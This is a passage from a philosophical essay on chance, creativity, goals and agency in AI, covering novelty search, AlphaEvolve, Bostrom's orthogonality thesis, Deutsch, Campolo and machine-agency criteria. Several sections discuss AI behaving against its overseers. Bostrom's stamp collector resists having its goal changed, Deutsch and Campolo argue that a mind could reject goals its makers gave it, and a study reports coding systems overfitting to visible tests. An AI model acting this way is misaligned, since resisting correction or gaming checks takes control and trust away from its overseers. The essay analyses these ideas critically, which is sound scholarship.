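Noise can also be added before the model starts writing. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on small artificial tasks designed to resemble creative work. The paper starts with the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents such a riddle has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

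In one task, the model learns about a hidden network of "parents" and their "children" from examples. Each example names two children followed by the parent they share, and the model has to produce new triplets of the same kind. In another task, it has to find three points in a network that are all connected to one another. In two more, it has to produce a scrambled list of links that would form a circle or a line if rearranged.

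These tasks have the advantage that a computer can check every answer. Nagarajan and colleagues scored a model by

number of different outputs that are correct and new / total number of outputs.

Suppose a model produces 100 triplets, of which 60 are correct. If 20 of the correct triplets are copied from the training examples and the other 40 include only 25 different triplets, the model's score is 0.25. Incorrect, copied and repeated triplets all lower the score.

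To add noise at the start, they used what they call *seed-conditioning*. They put a meaningless string of random characters before each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings and let it continue. Even greedy decoding then produced varied and correct answers, doing about as well as temperature sampling in some conditions and better in others. Gemma 2B, the larger of their two main models, scored almost nothing with temperature sampling unless it also had the random strings.

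Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why this works. They suggest that a random string may help the model settle on one idea at the start and then make later choices that fit that idea. With temperature sampling, the model has to allow for many possible ideas at every step. Using a random string resembles a two-stage model, in which chance sets the starting point and a fixed process works out the rest, but the experiment doesn't show that the network compares options and selects one.

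The training method also made a large difference. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it, so in the first task it can learn to predict the parent from the two children without learning to choose a parent first. Training Gemma 2B to predict several tokens at once raised its scores nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved hidden networks, mainly because it copied less from its training examples.

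These were small models on artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to large ones. Seed-conditioning also requires special training, and on two tasks the smaller model benefited only when sampling was restricted to the 50 most probable tokens, a common setting. But the experiment is a clear example of how randomness can be useful without having any meaning. The random strings only made the model give different answers, and all the information about the network of parents and children came from the model.

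### A random walk through memory

*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (Briegel, 2018) describes an artificial agent that uses chance before it acts. Briegel accepts that randomness alone doesn't make an agent free, because an agent that follows a random program is no freer than one that follows a deterministic program. He thinks chance can contribute to freedom if it operates on the agent's own memories, in a process he calls *projective simulation*.

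The agent stores its experience as a network of "clips", which are short fragments of what it has perceived and done. The process works like this:

1. Something the agent perceives activates a related clip.
2. That clip activates a neighbouring one, with a probability that depends on the link between them, and so on. The result is a random walk through memory.
3. Along the way, the agent may alter clips or combine them into episodes that never happened.
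4. When the walk reaches a clip with a certain feature, the agent acts.
5. The outcome of the action changes the network. If it earns a reward, for example, the links that led to it become more likely.

A robot that comes to a closed door might remember pushing a box and then push the door. Another time, the walk through its memory might go from the door to a drawer with a handle, and the robot might combine the two and pull the door by its handle, which it has never done before. If that works, the robot becomes more likely to think of handles next time.

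Briegel explains persuasively why this randomness is different. A random change to a circuit in a computer would probably just make the computer malfunction, whereas a random change to a clip produces a variation on something the agent has experienced, so it has a fair chance of being useful. The agent can also try out the variation in memory before trying it in the world. The daydreaming woman on the train may have been doing something similar, but without going on to act.

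He also holds that the randomness should come from quantum physics, because otherwise the agent would still be determined by its past. But his explanation doesn't require this, since a seeded random number generator would produce the same kind of variations on the same memories, and they would make just as much sense.

Briegel hesitates to credit the sea slug *Aplysia* with any freedom because he thinks its actions are simple reflexes. Brembs disagrees, citing evidence that its feeding movements are highly variable and that it can learn to make them more regular. This makes *Aplysia* a poor example of an animal that acts by reflex. Still, Briegel's main requirement for freedom is a memory that the animal can run through without acting on it, and variable feeding movements aren't evidence of that.

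### Can agency be purely quantum?

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a wholly quantum system couldn't be an agent at all. If quantum chance were the source of freedom, one might instead expect such a system to be an especially free agent. The paper defines an agent as something that can model the world, use that model to compare the consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. A person deciding whether to walk or take the bus fits this definition, but bacteria don't.

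To compare two actions, an agent has to apply each of them to its model of the situation, so it needs two copies. Copying is easy for ordinary information, but the *no-cloning theorem* says that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Suppose a device correctly copies two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. A quantum system can also be in a combination of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the device must treat each part of the combination as it would on its own. The output is therefore

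a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

But two real copies of the combination would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if a or b is 0, in which case there was no combination to begin with.

Imperfect copies are possible, but their quality drops quickly as more are made. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method that works equally well for every state scores 5/6 for each of two copies and approaches 2/3 as the number of copies grows. An agent with many options would therefore compare them using very poor models.

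Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment contains as many identical copies as the agent needs. Linearity still prevents the agent from choosing reliably. When its comparison produces a combination of "the first action is better" and "the second is better", it performs a mixture of the two actions. In one example, the agent aims to get a system as close as possible to |0⟩ by either leaving it alone or flipping it. Leaving it alone without deliberating would score 0.75, but the agent's procedure scores only about 0.625.

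The argument doesn't apply to human beings or any other large object. Contact with their surroundings makes large objects settle into a limited set of stable states, and a device can copy states from a known set. The argument also doesn't rule out a role for quantum chance in decisions. Adlam and colleagues are neutral about determinism and require only that modelling and selection not be *entirely* random.

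They do raise a difficulty for Kane, who thinks that an effort to choose between conflicting motives involves many small undetermined nudges. Suppose someone is in a quantum combination of intending A and intending B, and then thinks of considering C. To do so, she needs a new model of her situation, and it isn't clear how she could make one in that state. Adlam and colleagues leave this as a challenge. Kane could avoid it by saying that chance comes in only after deliberation ends, but then chance would settle the choice independently of her reasons.

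### Agency, thought and chance

Agents can make good use of chance. The bacterium's random turns help it find sugar without knowing where the sugar is, but only because it regulates *how often* it turns. An agent could still pursue its own goals in a completely predictable world. If free will requires indeterminism, it requires chance, but something else must still make the choice the agent's own. In two-stage models, the agent's reasons do this, as compatibilists already thought.

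Chance can supply new combinations of thoughts and keep a stimulus from determining them, but it can't make them appropriate. Briegel's agent relies on its memories for that, and the models with random strings rely on their training. Chance isn't needed for unlimited range either, because finite rules can produce it.

Thought may not need chance for variety. If someone asks a woman about her weekend twice, she will probably answer differently the second time, if only because she remembers the first. Her experiences keep changing her, so she never hears the question in quite the same state. A language model that uses greedy decoding and keeps no memory between conversations begins each one in the same state, so in principle it gives the same answer to the same question. Random sampling adds some of the variety that would otherwise come from a history.

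## Does creative thought need a goal, and can it revise one?

Chance can supply new ideas, but most will be worthless, so a creative thinker needs a way to decide which to keep. An obvious way is to keep the ones that lead towards a goal. A mathematician who wants a proof drops the approaches that get her no closer and works on the ones that do. If no other way worked, creative thought would depend on goals. Computer scientists have used simulated robots to test whether another way works, because a program can breed robots for a particular goal or for none.

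### Novelty search

In some problems, moving directly toward the goal makes it harder to reach. A woven finger trap, for example, tightens when you pull, so you have to push your fingers together first to get out. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive, because someone who keeps only the attempts that look like progress will discard the ones that lead to the answer. They proposed *novelty search*, a method that ignores the goal and keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before.

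In their main test, a simulated robot has a limited time to get through a maze. It senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns these signals into movements. Novelty search looks for a good network like this:

1. Start with a population of simple networks.
2. Let each network drive the robot, and record only where the robot ends up.
3. Compare that place with the end points of the other robots in the population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
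4. Give the network a higher score the further its end point is from its nearest neighbours. If the score is high enough, add the robot to the archive.
5. Breed new networks from the highest scorers, with small random changes that sometimes add connections, and repeat.

The score of a robot that ends at point x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points of other robots, and dist is the square of the ordinary distance. If k is 3, a robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 1, 1 and 2 units away, scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot in an empty corner, with neighbours 10, 10 and 20 units away, scores 200. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

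For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with a score for ending close to the goal, and again with random scores. They ran each version 40 times on two mazes:

| What the program rewarded | Easier maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Ending close to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

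(The 3 appears as 4 elsewhere in the paper.) Even on the easier maze, the objective-driven search needed about three times as many attempts.

The hard maze has dead ends that stop close to the goal. The objective-driven search scores robots by how close they get to the goal, so it favours robots in these dead ends and discards those on the right route, which first leads away from the goal. Novelty search soon fills the dead ends with robots, after which further robots that end up there no longer score as novel.

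Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search had a smaller advantage with a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Early robots fall over. A search that rewards distance may settle on robots that fall a long way forwards. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once it has used up the simple ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those from the objective-driven search walked 2.88 metres.

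### Is novelty just another goal?

One can object that novelty is itself an objective, since novelty search scores every robot and breeds from the highest scorers, just as the objective-driven search does. Lehman and Stanley (2011) reply in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that an objective normally describes where a search should go. Novelty doesn't favour any part of the maze. It depends on where earlier robots have been, so what counts as novel keeps changing.

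The reply answers only part of the objection. The experiments show that a search can solve a problem without aiming at the solution, but they don't show that it can succeed without any standard for what to keep. The search with random scores, which had no such standard, failed in 36 of 40 runs on the hard maze.

The experimenters also helped by choosing what counted as a difference in behaviour. They recorded where each robot ended up, which suits a task that requires reaching a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley instead recorded only how far from the goal each robot stopped, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as behaving the same. But novelty search could also work with a much broader description of behaviour. Recording each robot's position at 200 moments along its route gave robots far more ways to differ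 without making the search significantly worse at solving the maze.

The outer walls mattered more. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could earn a high novelty score by wandering into empty space in a slightly new direction, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective-driven search solved it in 2 of 100, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In their separate experiment with 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search solved significantly more than the other methods did, but no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with the longest routes.

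This is a serious limit on applying the method to thinking, because the range of possible thoughts is unbounded. Someone who wanted only to have new thoughts could recite longer and longer numbers for the rest of her life. Lehman and Stanley recognise the problem and suggest restricting which behaviours count as novel, but then someone has to choose the restriction.

Their Picbreeder example is closer to human creativity. Visitors to this website breed pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of variations, and others can continue from the results. Visitors have produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, usually from earlier pictures that looked nothing like them. Those who set out to breed a particular kind of picture often failed. When researchers gave the website's own algorithm a finished picture as its target, it couldn't effectively breed that picture again.

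Picbreeder as a whole has no goal, but each visitor has a small one, such as making the picture in front of her more attractive. Someone also had to notice that a blob was starting to look like a car. As in two-stage models of choice, variation comes first and a separate process then selects. The selector needs taste but doesn't need to know in advance what it will find.

### Open-endedness

If novelty isn't enough, a definition of creative output must also exclude an endless stream of new numbers. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system *open-ended* if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to learn from it.

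Suppose the observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of her error and E for its average over any randomness in the output. The two conditions are:

- *Novel:* for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If she stops learning at any point, harder surprises always lie ahead.
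- *Learnable:* for every T and all earlier times t < t′, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the past she has seen, the better she predicts.

A program that counts in binary fails the first condition, because anyone who knows the rule can predict every numeral. A television showing random noise fails it too. The observer can learn how often each shade of grey appears, but after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to an unrelated kind of noise, each new channel surprises the observer, but earlier channels don't help her predict later ones, so the sequence isn't learnable.

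The definition is relative to an observer, so the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs surprising and learns from them. A mouse can't learn anything from them, and an alien who knows far more about aircraft isn't surprised. Whether a remark is appropriate also depends on what other people can make of it, so the definition is a promising way to express part of what separates free thought from random thought. But it is a demanding standard, because it would exclude a person who runs out of surprising things to say at 60, even though that person still thinks freely.

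Open-endedness doesn't exclude goals. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, a program that became better than any human at the board game Go, partly by playing against itself. As training continued, it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could study them and improve their own play. Its only goal was to win, which left room for discovery because Go has so many possible positions and beating a stronger opponent always requires better play. However long it played, though, AlphaGo would not have come up with ideas about anything other than Go.

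Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models weren't open-ended, at least for an observer who could model their training data. A model that has learned a fixed body of text can't keep surprising someone who has also learned it. They acknowledged that this might change if something outside the model checked its ideas and fed the results back to it. Since then, researchers have built many systems that do this.

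### Discovery by optimising a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how it keeps a population of computer programs and uses language models to propose changes to them. A scoring function then tests each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. If the problem is to pack circles into a square, for example, the score might measure how well a program packs them. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), AlphaEvolve beat the previous record on about one in five of the more than fifty unsolved mathematics problems that researchers gave it.

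This objective-driven search works, although the same kind of search failed in the hard maze. One likely reason is that the changes to the robot's network were random, whereas a language model draws on the large body of mathematics and code it has learned from. It can suggest a completely different approach in one step, without going through a series of worse programs first. Many of these systems also borrow from novelty search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, one of which keeps a varied archive of programs and another of which rejects programs that aren't novel enough.

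A rising score can also make a system look more inventive than it is. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common kind of change was adjusting numbers in an existing program. Each change to a program's basic structure was more likely to help, but the systems made such changes less often. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Optimising the score also sometimes had little to do with solving the problem. When the researchers retested solutions to the programming problems on hidden test cases, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their solutions suited the visible tests too closely.

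A fixed goal can lead to real discoveries when a computer can check how close each attempt comes to it. Many creative problems have no such check. Nobody can score the first half of a novel by its distance from the finished book, and a scientist who wonders what is worth investigating has nothing to score yet. In AlphaEvolve, people choose the problem and write the scoring function. The system can't decide that the problem isn't worth solving, even though it can replace every program in its population.

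### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) against expecting a sufficiently intelligent system to make that decision for itself. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants its final goal for its own sake and everything else as a means to it. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis plausible, since the same skills would help one person run a hospital and another collect every stamp in the world.

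The thesis is about which combinations are possible. Bostrom argues separately that an agent would usually keep its goal. Suppose a very capable machine's only goal is to collect stamps. It expects to end up with 1,000 stamps if it keeps this goal, or 1,000 coins and 10 stamps if it comes to care about coins instead. Because it still cares only about stamps when it compares these futures, it values the first at 1,000 and the second at 10. It therefore has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing the goal.

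This argument works only for an agent that looks ahead and cares about the distant future. A machine that only wants to finish today's crossword has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals if others could see them and would cooperate only if they liked them, though it would still be making the change to serve the goals it already had.

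### Can a mind reject the goal it was given?

The physicist David Deutsch has a very different view of intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he described people as "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He later applied this idea to artificial minds in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). An artificial mind with the same ability could criticise any idea, and Deutsch considers a goal an idea like any other, so the mind could reject any goal its makers gave it. If they prevented this, they would have limited what it could think, and it wouldn't be a universal explainer.

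Deutsch's argument fits well with the idea that free thought is unlimited in range, because a thinker that can think about anything can think about its own goals. The stamp-collecting machine could ask why it collects stamps, learn that a programmer had typed "stamps" into a file, and see that this is no reason to want them.

But the stamp collector might go on wanting stamps. A woman who learns that her taste for sugar comes from ancestors who were short of food doesn't stop liking sugar. Deutsch has to assume that criticism can change what a mind wants as well as what it believes. Bostrom assumes that a mind can become arbitrarily good at planning and prediction while its reasoning remains unable to change its final goal. Both may be right about the stamp collector. It could have the ability to reject its goal but never use it, because rejecting the goal wouldn't help it get anything it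 wants.

People leave religions, change careers and stop wanting revenge. These changes seem to support Deutsch, but it is hard to tell whether someone has changed a final goal or only a means. Suppose a lawyer gives up a well-paid job to teach. She may have stopped caring about money, or she may have wanted respect all along and found that money didn't bring it. Either explanation fits her choice, and she may not know which is true. People who decide to have no children aren't clear evidence either. They go against what natural selection favoured, but selection gave them desires for sex and affection, not the goal of having as many descendants as possible, and they may still have those desires.

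### Campolo's free agents

In *Free agents* (2023), Michele Campolo proposed building an agent whose reasoning can change its goals, to create a machine with its own understanding of good and bad. In Campolo's view, a machine that perfectly follows a moral code lacks this understanding because its behaviour depends on the designer's understanding.

A free agent has three main components. It builds a model of the world from experience and reasoning, which Campolo represents as a network of possible situations connected by the actions that lead between them. It has an *evaluation*, which assigns a number to each situation, and it tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. It also learns to reason by performing "mental actions" in a private workspace, much as a person learns to picture an object and rotate it in her head. The designer chooses the first evaluation, but the agent can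 revise it through reasoning. In one of Campolo's examples, a believer who becomes an atheist stops valuing prayer.

The freedom here is freedom of thought. *Free agents* allows that such an agent might only be able to answer "yes" or "no" to a user's questions. It might still have worked out for itself what it thinks is good.

The difficult step is from reasoning to motivation. Suppose the agent concludes that honesty matters more than whatever its evaluation currently rewards. It could store this conclusion as one more fact about the world and carry on as before. Campolo considers two solutions. One is to assume that beliefs about value make the agent update its evaluation, because some facts, such as the existence of extreme suffering, seem to motivate complex agents. The other is to build in a mechanism that makes the update. Campolo imagines a robot that comes to believe yellow is the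 most important colour but still acts on its original rules. A monitor detects when the robot's actions conflict with its beliefs about value and gradually replaces the old rules, until the robot chooses yellow shoes over red ones.

The second solution is more convincing because it doesn't assume what it has to explain. But the mechanism works much like a goal supplied by the designer, roughly "do what you conclude is valuable", which the agent didn't arrive at by reasoning. Campolo accepts that such an agent might not be completely free. By that standard people aren't completely free either, because nobody reasons their way into caring what they conclude. And a goal of this kind leaves the agent far more choice about what to pursue than the goal of collecting stamps does.

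The design also depends on reasoning to lead agents to good values. Campolo expects free agents to converge on similar values to some extent, but doesn't know how far, and compares a badly raised agent to a man whose upbringing in a cult has distorted both his ideas and his way of reasoning. A reader commenting on the essay objects that learning about people's values doesn't make anyone share them, and recalls stories of sociopaths who were taught to care about others and used what they learned to manipulate people better. These are only anecdotes, but the objection is a good one. It isn't obvious why two agents who start with different evaluations should end up agreeing, even if they reason equally well.

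Campolo claims only that an agent's design strongly affects what it will come to value, not that the orthogonality thesis is false. According to *Free agents*, Wolfhart Totschnig makes the bolder claim that any fully general intelligence must be able to revise its goals, because how it understands a goal, and whether it thinks the goal is valid, depend on its understanding of the world. Learning can certainly change what a goal means. A machine told to make people happy would act differently once it learned that pleasure and happiness aren't the same. But this new interpretation of its goal doesn't yet give it a reason to give the goal up.

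Nobody has shown that a free agent would work. Campolo describes the design but supplies no program, and suggests one way to begin with existing technology. People could ask a language model what training objective would produce a more ethical model, train a new model with that objective, and repeat. Campolo counts the people and the model together as the agent in that case, which seems right, since the people decide whether to accept each answer.

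### Thought without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a thinker with no goals to protect or revise. They fear that a highly capable agent with the wrong goals would be very dangerous, and would prefer to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without trying to change anything. One part would produce theories to explain observations and estimate how likely each is. Another would use those theories to answer questions.

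Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will survive a flood. The system gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the foundations are sound, in which case the bridge has a 90% chance of surviving. It gives 0.3 to the theory that the river has worn them away, in which case the chance is 20%. Its answer is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

An agent that wanted the bridge repaired might give a lower figure to alarm the council. The Scientist AI is meant to have no preference about what happens to the bridge. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the AI to estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

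Even a system that only answers questions has to choose what to think about, and choosing seems to require aims. Endlessly many theories fit any set of observations, and no computer can work through them all. Asked whether a bridge is safe, a useful system would spend its time on the foundations rather than the colour of the paint, because the foundations make more difference to the answer. To do that reliably, it needs an aim, even if that aim is only accuracy.

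Accuracy is an aim, but unlike saving the bridge, it concerns the system's own answers, and the system can pursue it entirely by thinking. So the objection shows that useful thinking needs a standard, much as novelty search did, but not that it needs agency in the sense of acting on one's surroundings. The distinction could break down if the system's answers affect what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail can frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which can make the forecast come true, and a system that aimed only at accuracy would have no reason to avoid this. Its designers could reduce this risk by having it predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

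People can also supply the questions, so the system has much less need to choose them itself. But a system that thinks about bridges only when someone asks about them still depends on a stimulus, however many topics it can cover. To think freely, it would need to come up with topics without being asked.

People daydream without choosing their topics, although the topics often come from goals they already have. A system with no concerns of its own would have to get its topics from somewhere else, such as chance or its training text.

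## Do artificial systems meet the criteria for agency drawn from biology?

The designers of the Scientist AI want a system that thinks without being an agent. Many companies want roughly the opposite, and sell language models with tools and memory as "agents". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers tend to describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or much moral responsibility, and sees a tension between this use of the word and the philosophical one. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents give reasons for treating them as agents but rarely ask whether artificial agency is possible. One way to address that question is to test artificial systems against the criteria that biologists and philosophers have proposed for living things.

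### The three conditions applied to language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009. They conclude that language models don't meet the individuality and normativity conditions at all, and only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry.

To be an individual, a system has to produce or at least sustain itself. People build the model, supply its electricity and repair the machines it runs on, and nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the network, or the network, which is a fixed series of operations on that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running. A bacterium doesn't raise this problem, because it makes its own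 membrane.

Language models fail the normativity condition because, unlike living things, they don't deteriorate when they perform badly. During training, a formula chosen by engineers, called a loss function, measures how wrong their predictions are. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't do so unprompted. This argument is weaker now that developers train many models to check their reasoning as they go. The first argument still applies, because even a model that corrects all its errors wouldn't deteriorate if it left one in.

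On interactional asymmetry, Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to something rolling downhill. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then the prompt and the network determine its path, with some chance involved. But each token it generates becomes part of its next input, so the model partly shapes its own path. Agentic systems do this much more, and engineers can increase the effect by having them plan, check their own work and consult other models.

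A language model on its own keeps no record of what it has processed except the text itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. The comparison favours agentic systems more than Barandiaran and Almendros seem to intend. Leonard is clearly an agent, so keeping goals and memories in a file doesn't alone rule out a system's being one.

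The table adds some of Potter and Mitchell's criteria, on which machines do better:

| Criterion | Bare language model | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: people make and maintain it | No, for the same reason |
| Interactional asymmetry | Slight: its output shapes its next step | Partial: it chooses when to search, run code or stop |
| Normativity | No: nothing is good or bad for it | No, unless having a goal is enough |
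| Endogenous activity | No: it waits for a prompt | Partial: it can carry on alone once started |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Doubtful: engineers design chips to be predictable | Doubtful |
| Multiple realisability | Yes: the same model runs on different hardware | Yes |
| Historicity | Yes, if training counts as learning | Yes, if training counts as learning |

Historicity is important because Potter and Mitchell trace a bacterium's norms to what worked for its ancestors. Training also preserves what worked, by adjusting a network's connections to make its predictions more accurate. If a history of success can give a cell norms, it isn't obvious why it couldn't give a network any. But what the bacterium's ancestors did affected whether they survived, while a bad prediction leads only to an adjustment.

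Language models' output looks purposeful even if they aren't agents. Barandiaran and Almendros, who call a model like ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", attribute this to the training text. People wrote that text for many purposes, and the models reproduce its structure without having those purposes. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts their view that language models aren't agents and infers that a person and a model can't, strictly speaking, make sense of something together, because that takes two autonomous agents. It still allows that talking with a model may increase or reduce the *person's* autonomy.

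### Mimicry and pre-set objectives

The verdict on today's models leaves open whether better ones might pass. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, considers it extremely unlikely that any algorithm ever will. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism constantly manufactures its own parts.
2. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing, and its other goals grow out of that one.
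3. An algorithm doesn't manufacture itself. People supply its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on.
4. So an algorithm's goals always come from outside, and it only ever acts on someone's behalf.

On this view, more data and computing power would make the imitation of agency more convincing without making it real. Putting the algorithm in a robot wouldn't help either, because engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, whereas an organism's code and its physical workings are inseparable. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

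The weak step is from the third claim to the fourth, because where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is now. A woman may love the cello only because her father played it to her every evening, and the love is still hers. Jaeger needs a reason why a machine could never make a goal its own in the way she did. The fact that a machine doesn't manufacture its parts is an odd reason, since she didn't come to love the cello by manufacturing cells.

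Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, put more weight on what machines do. They require an agent to interact with its environment, to act without constant direction and to adapt through experience. A bacterium does all this to survive. They argue that current AI systems only optimise outcomes people specified beforehand, and that language models can't learn from events as they happen.

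This understates what agentic systems can do, since they can read an error message and try a different command. Bacteria also have pre-set objectives. A bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal, and it inherited its attraction to sugar. If a goal fixed in advance rules out agency, then bacteria aren't agents. But a bacterium's goal serves the bacterium itself, so the argument has to rest on self-maintenance.

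Formosa and colleagues are more convincing about the further capacities that make a mature person autonomous. Such a person can generate and rank her own goals, and can examine and change her values. She also has a decent range of options, unlike the man in the philosopher Joseph Raz's example, who is stuck in a pit and can choose only whether to drink his last drop of water now or later. Formosa and colleagues think current AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' "values" and the systems can't revise them. But people who grew up under oppression are still agents, so the comparison is a good argument that the systems lack autonomy but does little to show that they lack agency. Formosa and colleagues leave open that a future machine might have basic agency, even without consciousness.

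### The case for machine agency

None of these arguments would persuade someone who defines agency by what a system can do. List applies the same three conditions for free will (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) to machines and people, though only the first is a condition for agency.

List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of how things should be, or rankings of outcomes. Many AI systems seem to have both in this sense. A critic can reply that language models only produce statistically likely text, and that they contradict themselves from one prompt to the next, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List answers, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that although training rewards a model only for good predictions, accurate beliefs may greatly help it predict. Someone who has to complete the sentence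 "The train from Prague to Vienna heads …" does better if she knows where the cities are. Whether models have such beliefs is then largely an empirical question. List cites an experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models had learned to represent places and dates internally, in ways that changed little with the wording of the prompt.

List also thinks that an intentional explanation implies that the agent had alternatives. If a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, investigators want to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping. An explanation that cites the car's goals and its representation of the road treats stopping as something it could have done. To test for causal control, List would check whether the car's behaviour varies with these goals and representations, and whether they explain it better than the details of the algorithm do.

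List treats the fact that a system can be usefully explained in this way as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett takes it to be what agency is. This makes List's view less vulnerable to the charge that agency depends on the observer. But it also means that a system could fit the explanation without being an agent, just as someone can have a driving licence and be unable to drive.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) claims that language models that keep their plans and memories in writing seem to have beliefs on one well-known theory. On that theory, having a belief means having a sentence in an inner "language of thought" that plays the right part in reasoning and action. These systems store English sentences and consult them before acting, so English would be their language of thought. On a stricter theory, a belief is whatever plays the part that psychologists discover beliefs to play in *human* minds.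 A system built so differently from a person might then have no beliefs.

### Voyager and the imagined drone

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further than List and argues that some existing systems already meet all three conditions. His main example is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a game of building and exploring. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes how it works. One component, which uses the language model GPT-4, proposes a task that the character hasn't yet done. Another writes a short program to do it. A third, the critic, checks the result, and if the attempt failed, Voyager uses the critic's comments in the next attempt. Voyager saves successful programs in a library and can build on them later, so it gradually takes on harder tasks.

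According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela thinks nobody can observe any mind from the inside, so something has what he calls "functional" free will if we have to assume that it makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour. Voyager sets itself goals, could pursue others, and acts on its plans. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela says the same of an imagined killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft, and that he thinks we can't understand and predict such systems without assuming that they make free choices.

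We don't need to mention free will to explain why Voyager keeps finding new tasks, because its designers built a component to propose them. But if someone asks why the character is digging for iron, "it wants to make a pickaxe" is a more useful answer than a list of GPT-4's calculations, and it lets us predict what the character will do if the first mine is empty. This is decent evidence for goal-directed behaviour in Voyager. The drone isn't evidence, because it is imaginary and its author decides how it behaves.

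List agrees with much of this but doesn't claim that current systems have free will. He also dislikes the word "functional" because it might suggest a lesser kind of freedom than some physical kind. He thinks there is only one kind, and that it belongs to the agent as a whole, not to the computer it runs on.

Voyager also shows how much the two approaches differ. Its character can die in the game, but it comes back to life, and the program that controls it is unharmed. Under the biological standard, this means that Voyager never had anything at stake, but it makes no difference under the functional standard.

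### Can information processing provide a minimum?

Kagan and colleagues look for common ground in a condition that any agent would have to meet, whatever its materials. They don't trust behaviour alone, because the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck. They sort systems by how they process information instead:

- *Class I* systems only react. The output at time t is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, α scales it without depending on it, and ε is random noise. Apart from the noise, anyone who knew the output and the scaling could work out the input.
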